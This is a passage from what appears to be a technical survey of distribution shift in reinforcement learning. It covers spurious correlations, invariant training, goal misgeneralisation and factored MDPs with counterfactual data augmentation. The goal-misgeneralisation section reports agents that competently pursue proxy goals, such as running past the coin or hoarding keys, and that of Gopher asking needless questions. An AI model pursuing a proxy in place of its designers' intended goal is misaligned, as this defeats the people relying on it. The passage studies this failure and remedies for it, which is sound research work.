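Their definition uses the do-operator from causal inference, which stands for setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent retains. The policy confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

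R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. In the maze, an agent that follows its usual policy and arrives at the green cell always gets +1. If someone places it there, it gets +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

A goal-conditioned policy could still form the habit, even though it receives its goal at every step and has nothing to remember. In another of their mazes, the agent learned to ignore its row, which it could observe at every step, because it never left the top row. A policy that always swings an arm round one way for near-side goals could similarly learn to ignore the goal from halfway through the movement. If something then knocked the arm onto the other path, it would carry on to the wrong place. Relabelling helps less here than with the table's colour, because a substitute goal from later in the same trajectory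 still lies on the path the arm took.

More varied experience helps. The PPO agents' performance on the icy maze first rose and then fell as they settled on their preferred paths. DQN, which also learns from stored older experience, kept succeeding when it stored 100,000 steps but not when it stored 10,000. With the smaller store, taking a random action 10 per cent of the time fixed the problem. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in this maze, but not in one where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. The older or random steps have the same role as the mismatched 5 per cent in the colour example. An offline dataset of clean expert demonstrations may contain very few such steps.

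### Correlations with a hidden cause

Table colour and goal side might also correlate because of something outside the agent's control, such as a day shift that uses blue tables for near-side work. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, model such cases as state-confounded MDPs. An unobserved confounder c, drawn at each step from a distribution P^c, influences each variable in the next state:

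s′ᵢ ~ Pᵢ(· | s, a, c).

Ding and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. The sun and human activity influence both brightness and traffic, but brightness does not cause traffic. Ding and colleagues' method looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over all confounder distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, P^c. Ordinary robust methods instead guard against arbitrary changes to each transition, treating these changes as unstructured noise.

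A change in the confounder is not always covariate shift. In the example that Ding and colleagues use to prove an advantage over ordinary robust methods, only the first of T actions matters. In training, action 0 leads to a reward at every later step and action 1 leads to none. When the confounder flips, the two actions swap roles but the starting state looks the same, so the labelling rule has changed, as in condition (e). An ordinary robust policy chooses action 0 and may earn nothing after the first step. Because the starting state doesn't reveal whether the confounder has flipped, the best policy for the confounded problem chooses at random and earns half of the later rewards on average.

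Their experiments are closer to condition (b). In the Lift task, a simulated arm picks up a cube that is green on the left of the table and red on the right. At test the colours swap sides. In the Stack task, the cube and the plate it must go on are on the same side in training and on opposite sides at test. Rewards, relative to SAC's reward in training conditions, were:

| Method | Lift, training | Lift, swapped | Stack, training | Stack, swapped |
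|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAC with random noise in the states | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| DBC (bisimulation) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| RSC-SAC (Ding and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.77 |

DBC's low scores on the swapped tasks are weak evidence about invariance, because it had not learned the tasks in the first place. Random noise did not help because it blurred the cube's colour and position without pairing red with the left.

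RSC-SAC creates the missing pairs. It takes a recorded state and replaces the value of one variable with its value in another recorded state, chosen to differ as much as possible in that variable and as little as possible in the others. A learned model of cause and effect then predicts the reward and the next state. For the table, this would produce near-side goals on grey tables without anyone having to specify in advance that colour is the spurious variable. Ding and colleagues tested the method only on states given as lists of variables, not on images.

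Policies fail on Lift and Stack for different reasons. A policy for Lift can safely ignore cube colour, but a policy for Stack needs both positions. Ding and colleagues call the correlation in Lift a distraction correlation and the one in Stack a composition correlation. A penalty that pushed SAC to use fewer inputs made it more robust to distraction correlations but not to composition correlations. In terms of the split above, Stack changes P(u). It resembles the missing cells in the earlier table of starts and goals, and deleting an input cannot help.

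### When invariance training beats plain training

RSC-SAC invents new pairings, whereas invariant risk minimisation relies on the correlation already varying in strength between several training environments. It looks for a predictor that is optimal in all of them at once. The usual approximation minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + α ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where Rₑ is the loss in environment e and α sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient shows whether making all predictions more or less confident would lower the loss in that environment.

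Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this on text classification. In one set-up, they changed 20 per cent of the labels at random, then inserted a word that agreed with the resulting label 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. A predictor that relies on the word cannot have the right confidence in both environments, so it incurs the penalty. A predictor that relies on the meaning of the text can be right at most 80 per cent of the time, but it can be equally accurate in both environments. In the test data, the word always disagreed with the label.

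Across three datasets and three ways of creating the correlation, invariant training beat plain training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points in all nine tests where the correlation was reversed. When the correlation stayed as it was in training, invariant training did worse in all nine tests, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Which method is better therefore depends on how likely the correlation is to break.

The label noise makes this example concept shift rather than covariate shift. Suppose the text indicates one label and the inserted word the other. If the text is right 80 per cent of the time in training and the word 90 per cent, the odds that the word is right are 0.2 × 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.1, or 9 to 4. At test the word is always wrong, so the best prediction for the same input changes. A broken correlation is covariate shift only if the rest of the input determines the answer, as the goal's position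 does for the arm.

Invariant training also needs environments that differ enough. If colour matches the goal's side 95 per cent of the time in every batch of training data, the penalty doesn't favour the goal over the colour. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that when environments are very similar and a spurious feature already gives a low loss, a predictor based on that feature can satisfy the constraint. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the number of examples needed under one type of shift grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how far apart the environments are, so halving γ quadruples the number needed. They also show that, if a related problem is as hard as assumed, no efficient algorithm can find the invariant features in some cases where an exhaustive search could.

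The choice of environments may explain why earlier results were mixed. Grunenwald and colleagues review studies in which invariant training had no consistent advantage on naturally occurring groups of data, such as genres of text. It did better when researchers built the environments to vary a known bias. A robotics team that suspects table colour is the spurious feature could do the same by recording some sessions with a weaker link between colour and goal. Once the team knows that colour is the problem, though, balancing the data directly may be simpler.

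### Discarding features that matter

Methods that remove spurious features can also remove useful ones. Grunenwald and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty needed careful tuning when the shortcut was an actor's name, which has a meaning of its own. Ding and colleagues note that swapping values between states sometimes breaks real causal links. RSC-SAC worked well when it modified 20 to 70 per cent of the data, but did much worse in both training and test conditions when it modified more than 80 per cent.

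Whether a feature is spurious can depend on where the agent will work. An agent's location is very useful for choosing the next turn in a single maze, but misleading in a maze with different walls. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) trains movement skills for a simulated four-legged robot in one maze, using an encoder that keeps only what affects the robot's movement. A controller then learns to combine these skills in a new maze. The controller succeeded 83.9 per cent of the time, against 44.9 per cent for HILP, an earlier method whose skills depend on the full state. On new tasks in the original maze, HILP succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time against 66.4 per cent for the newer method, a difference within the margin of error.

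In a simpler test, a point had to navigate new mazes without further training, using a plan built from sampled positions. A goal-conditioned version of IQL given the raw coordinates reached 99.7 per cent of goals on one large-maze dataset, compared with 52.5 per cent for the method of Abbasfar and colleagues. A point's coordinates are its whole state, so discarding any of them has little benefit.

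The table's colour could also matter. If the grey tables are the sticky ones, colour is the policy's only sign of friction. A policy that observes colour can learn to push harder on grey tables, just as it could with a friction reading. An encoder trained to ignore colour would give both surfaces the same code and return the policy to condition (e).

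## Is pursuing the wrong goal a case of covariate shift?

An arm that follows the table's colour still receives the right goal as an input. Many agents receive no goal, only the state and, during training, a reward from which they must infer what to pursue. If pursuing either of two goals would have earned the same reward in every training situation, the agent may learn either one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a reinforcement learning agent can fail in a new environment. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it still acts capably but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward function from the one the designer intended.

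*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. Standing still would have scored about zero, so the agent did worse by following the wrong bot than by getting stuck.

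Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

p_agt averages over reward functions R that a goal-directed agent might maximise, and p_dev averages over fixed policies d that need not serve any goal, with η as the prior in each case. A policy misgeneralises if its test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new start had a 0.07 probability of being goal-directed.

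The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. The definition also lacks a threshold for "low" reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on varied levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then tested the agents with the coin in random places, agents ran past it.

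Success rates can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 test levels. But a policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

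Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The results were less encouraging in a maze experiment, where agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

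In another maze, the agent was trained with a yellow diagonal line as the reward, then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training rewards favoured neither choice, because they would have been identical whether the designer wanted lines or yellow objects.

The proxy doesn't have to match the intended goal perfectly in training. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

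The agent can also cause the change itself. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, with shields available for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In longer test episodes, they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples, although only apples had ever earned a reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

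### Why it fits the definition

Let x be the level together with the agent's current position, and y the best action. Moving the coin is a covariate shift because it changes how often each x occurs but not the best action for any x. The best action stays the same because the coin earns the same reward wherever it is. Shah and colleagues use the same framework, with a fixed target function and a new distribution of inputs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates changes in the starting state from changes in the reward mechanism, and moving the coin is a change in the starting state.

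The argument holds only if the policy observes the coin. If the coin is off the screen behind the agent, the image may look the same as it did in training even though the best action is now to turn back. The correct mapping from images to actions has then changed, as it does on the sticky surface in condition (e).

CoinRun also involves a broken correlation, between the coin and the end of the level. The table's colour indicated only which side the goal was on, so the arm still had to use the goal's coordinates to finish the task. Running to the end wall, by contrast, solves every training level, so training gives the agent no reason to use the coin.

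### What the label leaves open

Calling the change covariate shift does not help to predict whether an agent will seek the coin or run to the wall, just as it did not help to distinguish two policies that did equally well on the right half of the table. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a general version of this point. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge substantially outside those distributions, and the training method does not favor some agents that perform optimally in training over others, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The result does not establish how often this happens.

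Unfamiliar inputs do not always cause the failure, either. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. New expressions with zero, one or three unknowns are outside the support of these examples, so d₁ is 2 in each case. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, but with zero it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering, as if its goal were to ask at least one question.

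The distance d₁ also barely reflects the effect of the remedy in CoinRun. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels makes the failure much rarer but lowers d₁ only from nearly 2 to about 1.96. Those levels bring moved coins into the training support, so a designer can use the covariate-shift account to choose which levels to add. Predicting what the agent will do without them, or how many it needs, also requires some knowledge of the learner and its training objective.

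### Which goal the learner prefers

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or occur more often than the intended goal. Collecting a key, for example, happens more often than opening a chest.

A single agent can learn two different proxies. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy alongside a network that estimates the value of each situation. On 950 CoinRun images, the value estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The policy ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The value network had apparently learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

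Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects.

The 108 agents trained without distracting objects made fairly consistent choices. In 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Both experiments used PPO with convolutional networks, so a blanket rule about whether such agents rely more on shape or colour would have been wrong in one of them.

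Brown and Young's model gives an object with feature vector φ the value φ · Sw. The vector w changes during training, and the matrix S describes how salient each feature is to the network. Training on a goal g raises its value to a fixed level 1/τ. If all values start at zero, another object φ′ then has the value

V(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀg) / ‖Sᵀg‖².

Suppose S gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, with no interaction between features. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has 4/5 of the goal's value and a red plus sign has 1/5. If the agent next trains on blue crosses, it already values them highly, so it has little left to learn. Blue gains only 1/25 of the full value, compared with 1/5 in a new agent. Similarly, when two successive goals shared a feature, Brown and Young's agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

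The model has 57 fitted hyperparameters, which all agents share. When fitted only to one-stage agents, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture the effects of order. Fitting the model also requires data on what similar agents chose in test mazes, so a designer could not work out S from the training levels alone.

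### Average reward and worst-case regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines the training objective. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. In the original CoinRun experiment, α is 0 and β is close to 1.

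Ordinary training aims to maximise the average return over training levels, but in practice it stops at a policy whose average is within some small ε of the best. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training could stop at this policy, even though it can lose more than βC in deployment. For example, with α and ε both at 0.01, β at 1 and C at 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training but could lose more than 0.5 in deployment.

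The alternative objective uses regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the policy's own return. Minimax training minimizes the policy's worst-case regret, as if an adversary chose the levels. If the policy always ran to the corner, the adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they were in the original training data.

If the policy can observe the level, some policy has zero regret on all levels. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and so under every deployment distribution. α does not appear in this guarantee. The regret adversary picks levels based on the policy, unlike the adversary in Yang and colleagues' Theorem 3.2.

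The first result shows that ordinary training may produce the proxy policy, while the second is stronger and rules out large losses for any policy close to the minimax optimum. But the second result covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward is correct on them. If the designer's simulator can't move the cheese, the guarantee does not extend to mazes where the cheese has moved.

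### How well the theory holds up in experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second, where the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1.

With ordinary training, agents needed an α of around 10 per cent to learn the true goal in the corner and key worlds, but only 1 per cent in the dish world. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough. The share of distinguishing levels matters, but the share an agent needs depends on the task.

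The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. One of them, PLR⊥, stores and replays training levels on which the policy's estimated regret is high. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner world, every version learned the true goal when α was 1 per cent. With exact regret values, ACCEL learned it in all three worlds at every positive α tested.

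PLR⊥ has the same limitation as density reweighting, in that it cannot replay a type of level it has never sampled. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with an α of 0.

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return on each level, which is rarely available outside toy problems. The practical estimate subtracts the policy's current return from the highest return it has ever achieved on that level. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, the estimated regret is zero, although it misses two chests. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

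### Asking for help

If training cannot include levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, an agent could recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another with the coin in random places. The second agent served as the expert and chose the action whenever the first asked for help.

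In one set of tests, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities were unusually uncertain compared with training. It did better than it did without help, whichever of five measures of uncertainty was used. But it asked mostly at the end wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random times worked significantly better for the same number of requests.

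Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector. On the raw images, it did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. On the agent's internal features, it did about as well as asking at random.

To see how much the requests could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The controller given raw images asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. They infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no discernible effect on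 value estimates.

The images can therefore change a lot while the features that the policy uses barely change. The earlier test for spurious features was to delete a feature and see whether the shift disappears. Deleting the coin removes the shift, but the coin is the goal. A designer can therefore use the test only after deciding which features are irrelevant, and the rewards in the original training levels are not enough to decide that.

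Armstrong and colleagues obtained the missing information from a person. Their proprietary method, ACE, explored 50 test levels without rewards and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person can choose between them by comparing two images. After further training on test levels with the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, against 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. A version that maximised the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, reached 65.4 per cent. Some of the improvement over the standard agent may come from the extra practice on test levels.

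## When does a factored MDP explain success on new combinations of objects?

A robot arm can fail even when it has the right goal and the objects and positions are familiar, because its training data lack the combination. In condition (c), the arm has moved each of two blocks but never both in one episode, and now it must bring them together. The pair of positions lies outside the training support, so the covariate-shift account gives no guarantee. A factored MDP can fill this gap by assuming that each part of the state depends on only a few other parts at the previous step.

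### Parent sets

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, write a state as a list of variables x₁, …, xₙ and the transition probability as a product:

P(x′ | x) = P₁(x′₁ | u₁) × … × Pₙ(x′ₙ | uₙ).

Here uᵢ contains the current values of variable i's parent set, the variables that directly influence it. The parent set can include the action.

Their running example is an administrator who looks after a ring of computers. Whether a machine works at the next step depends on whether it and its neighbour work now, and on whether the administrator reboots it. Without a reboot, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if its neighbour has failed. A ring of 30 machines has about a billion states, but 120 probabilities, four per machine, describe how the ring changes when the administrator reboots nothing.

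Three blocks on a table, each with 100 possible positions, have 100³, or a million, joint arrangements. If the blocks do not affect one another, the effect of a given arm movement on a block depends only on that block's position, so there are only 300 block-position pairs to learn. Moving each block in turn while the other two stay put would cover all the pairs in about 300 arrangements, 0.03 per cent of the total.

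### Objects that interact only sometimes

Blocks can collide, however. Under the strict definition, if one block can ever influence another, it belongs to the other's parent set in every state. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) gives the example of a robot with two arms. The arms rarely touch, but because they can, each arm's next position formally depends on both arms.

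One solution is to define parent sets locally, by dividing the space of states and actions into regions that each have their own parent sets. A function called a mask takes the current state and action and returns a list of which variables influence which. When two blocks are far apart, the mask connects each block only to itself and the arm. When they touch, it also connects them to each other.

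Factoring still avoids most of the joint cases when objects interact only locally. Suppose the 100 positions form a ten-by-ten grid and blocks interact only in neighbouring cells. Two blocks can be neighbours in 684 ways, so the three possible pairs add 2,052 cases to the original 300. Clusters of all three blocks add about 9,000 more. The total is still about 1 per cent of the million joint arrangements.

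In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked how often each kind of structure occurs in eight simulated control tasks. They calculated how much a slight change in each current value changes each variable's next value. In four of the tasks, every variable influenced every other at some point. In the other four, between 5 and 19 per cent of the possible influences never appeared.

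Local structure was more common and often depended on contact. For example, when a robot finger let go of an object it was spinning, several influences disappeared until the next touch. Most of these tasks involve the joints of a single body, so they probably understate how independent several blocks on a table would be of one another.

Pandaram and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict the next state, and it did not recover this structure. Even when the training loss included the true influences, the network found far fewer absent influences than there were. The researchers counted an influence as absent only if it was below one millionth, so some of the remaining influences may have been too small to matter.

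### What the data must contain

Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, calculate how many examples a locally factored model needs. They assume finite sets of states and actions, and a learner that estimates probabilities by counting outcomes. Let k be the number of variables and |cᵢ| the number of values that variable i can take next. If the learner has at least

n = c k² |cᵢ| log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

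examples of each configuration of each parent set, where c is a constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ its predictions are within ε of the true distribution for every state and action. The k² arises because the errors of the k separate predictions add up. Each must therefore stay below ε/k, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

Apart from constants and the logarithm, the total number of examples is

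m k² (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k)

for m regions, compared with |S|²|A| for a model without factoring. With three blocks that never interact and a single action, this is 90,000 instead of 10¹². Collisions make m larger, and because each of k objects has 2^k possible parent sets, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of objects. For three blocks the effect is mild, since going from one region to eight only doubles the requirement.

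The condition on support matters more for unseen goals than the exact numbers. Importance weighting needs P_train(x) > 0 for every test input x, whereas a factored model needs only P_train(uᵢ) > 0 for each parent configuration uᵢ that occurs at test. These configurations need not have occurred together in the training data.

This satisfies condition (c) while the blocks stay apart, because the arm has already pushed each block through the relevant positions. Once the blocks touch, each belongs to the other's parent set, and the data must include similar contacts. If the arm only pushed a block through empty space, the data contain no examples of that block hitting another.

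The Push Left-Right task of Yang and colleagues does not meet condition (a), because a block's next position depends on its current position and the block was never on the left. Treating the arm and the block as separate variables would still leave the left half without data. Matrix completion has the same limit. Translation symmetry could fill the gap, but factoring does not imply it.

### Why the policy needs more than a factored model

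The guarantee covers predictions one step ahead. A policy depends on long-run consequences, which can involve every variable even when each step involves only a few.

In the ring of computers, a failure can spread by one machine per step. With four machines, the chance that a given machine works three steps from now depends on the current state of all four. A value function adds up rewards over all future steps, so it depends on the whole ring, even though the administrator earns a separate reward for each working machine. Koller (2013) notes in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* that the value function does not keep the structure of the process. *MoCoDA* makes the same point with pool balls. Balls that are far apart move independently for now, but a good shot depends on where all of them are because they may collide later.

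In condition (c), the two blocks depend on each other even if they never touch, because one arm has to move both. The positions of both blocks determine which to push first and where the arm should be afterwards. The original training episodes never required these choices, since only one block moved in each.

A value function can still be close to factored. Guestrin and colleagues approximate it by a weighted sum of terms that each depend on a few variables, and they used this method to solve problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. According to *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011), one term per machine is enough for a nearly optimal policy in a ring of four machines if failures are rare. Pitis and colleagues claim only that factored dynamics do not guarantee that a policy will generalise. They accept that some policies will do so without help, for instance when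 objects never interact.

### Swapping parts of recorded transitions

If the policy does not generalise to new combinations by itself, the designer can use the factored structure to create training examples of them. CoDA, which Pitis, Creager and Garg introduced in 2020, takes two recorded transitions, uses the mask to find parts that do not influence each other, and swaps one part between the transitions. It does this without predicting any physics.

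For example, in one recording the arm pushes block 1 while block 2 rests near the centre of the table. In another, block 2 rests near the right edge. Swapping block 2 between them gives a transition in which the arm pushes block 1 while block 2 rests near the edge. CoDA then applies the mask to this transition and discards it if the two blocks are now close enough to interact. With n transitions and m independent parts, there are up to nᵐ combinations, so 1,000 transitions with three parts could yield a billion. Hindsight relabelling is the special case in which the swapped part is the goal.

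Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a fixed dataset from a version of Pong, using a mask that a network had learned. With 25,000 real transitions, adding an equal number of swapped ones raised success from 13 to 44 per cent. With 250,000 real transitions, the gain was smaller, from 78 to 85 per cent.

Another experiment, with bouncing shapes, tested one network in two roles. The agent learned faster when the network only detected which shapes interacted, but did poorly when it trained on the network's predictions of how the shapes would move. Detecting an interaction may thus be easier than predicting its result. The true mask worked better than the learned one in every task.

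Swapping also assumes that the same physical laws hold in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of which is icy. Suppose one recording came from the sticky table in condition (e) and the other from the normal table. If the policy could not observe friction, a swapped transition might be impossible on either table.

CoDA can swap only parts that have no influence in common, a further limit that matters for condition (c). If a robot sweeps two boxes at once with a hook, each box's parent set contains the hook, the action and the box itself. If every recorded sweep moved only one box, CoDA therefore cannot produce a two-box sweep by swapping separate parts.

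### Predicting the missing combinations

MoCoDA, which extends CoDA, replaces the swap with a learned model of the dynamics. It has four steps:

1. Sample new combinations. MoCoDA fits a distribution to the recorded values of each parent set. For the two boxes, it draws values for the hook, the action and box 1, then draws a position for box 2 that fits the same hook and action. Each parent set looks much as it did in the data, but the pair of boxes can be new.
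2. Predict the transitions. A locally factored model, trained on the original data, predicts each object's next state from its own parent set.
3. Label the rewards. The designer's reward function scores each generated transition for the new task.
4. Train the policy. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns from the generated and recorded transitions together.

Some combinations can be sampled far more often than others. If each of three blocks is in a useful position in one recording in 100, all three are in useful positions together in one sample in a million. Pitis and colleagues therefore tried two corrections. MoCoDA-U spreads the samples evenly over every combination the sampler can produce. MoCoDA-P favours combinations that matter for the new task, so it needs some knowledge of that task.

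### Results in navigation and with two boxes

The first test used a point moving in a square. The data contained movements from left to right and from bottom to top, but none along the diagonal. In most of the square, horizontal actions affect only the horizontal coordinate and vertical actions only the vertical one. In the top right quarter, each action affects both coordinates.

Pitis and colleagues compared three models of the dynamics. One had no factoring, one treated the two directions as independent everywhere, and one used the correct local structure. Their mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, were:

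| Model | Recorded data | New combinations (MoCoDA) | Random states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not factored | 0.14 | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| Globally factored | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3.17 |
| Locally factored | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.03 |

On new combinations, the unfactored model's error rose almost sevenfold, while the locally factored model's error rose by less than half. Most of this advantage came from separating the two directions at all, since the globally factored model did nearly as well despite being wrong in one quarter of the square.

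The last column is evidence for the condition on support. The locally factored model's error was about nine times as large on random states and actions as on recorded data. The random states and actions include parent configurations that never occurred in the data, such as a leftward movement. Knowing the structure helped, but it did not make up for the missing configurations.

The policies also reached the goal in fewer steps. With TD3-BC, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the actions in its training data, the average fell from 40.0 to 21.0. This is weaker evidence for factoring, because CoDA reached 21.4 and even predictions for random states and actions lowered the average to 26.1.

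CQL, the pessimistic method that struggled with unseen goals in Yang and colleagues' experiments, improved from 45.8 to 22.8 steps. Its pessimism probably does less harm once the generated data cover the diagonal.

The two-box task is much closer to condition (c). A simulated robot used a hook to sweep boxes to one side of a table. In each of the recorded episodes it swept exactly one box and left the other near the centre. The new task was to sweep both to the same side. Success rates, in per cent, were:

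| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| MoCoDA | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| MoCoDA, model not factored | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| MoCoDA-P | 64.7 | 84.0 |
| MoCoDA-P, model not factored | 15.3 | 26.0 |

BCQ is another offline algorithm, which chooses among actions resembling those in the data. CQL failed with every dataset, including the generated ones.

New combinations clearly made the task learnable, but the first improvement did not require a factored model. With TD3-BC, success reached 29.3 per cent even when an unfactored model predicted the transitions. That version still relied on the factoring assumption, because it used the parent sets to sample its combinations.

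The factored model mattered much more after rebalancing, which raised success from 38.7 to 84.0 per cent with a factored model but did not help with an unfactored one. Rebalancing puts more weight on unusual pairs of box positions, for which an unfactored model has the fewest relevant examples. Each average comes from three training runs, but the gap between 84 and 26 per cent is far larger than the variation between runs.

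Pitis and colleagues supplied the object variables and the interaction mask in both tasks. For the boxes, they assumed that the hook always influences both boxes, and that the boxes influence each other only when they are within 5 cm. The first assumption is wrong whenever the hook isn't touching a box, yet the method still worked. Adding an influence that isn't there makes the parent sets larger, which requires some more data, whereas leaving out a real one would make the predictions wrong.

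The sampler used the parent sets for separated boxes even when the boxes touched, so some of its samples fell outside what the model had learned about collisions. Pitis and colleagues considered this mostly harmless because many of those samples had the boxes overlapping, which cannot happen. A task that required one box to push another would be a harder test.

### Learning which objects interact

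Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to learn the mask. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) says that object i interacts with object j if removing i would change the probability of what j does next.

The method trains a model that can predict each object's movement while ignoring any chosen object. For each recorded transition, it compares the probability of the actual outcome with and without object i, and counts a large enough difference as an interaction. A second network learns to predict these interactions directly. Training alternates between the two networks, using each to improve the other.

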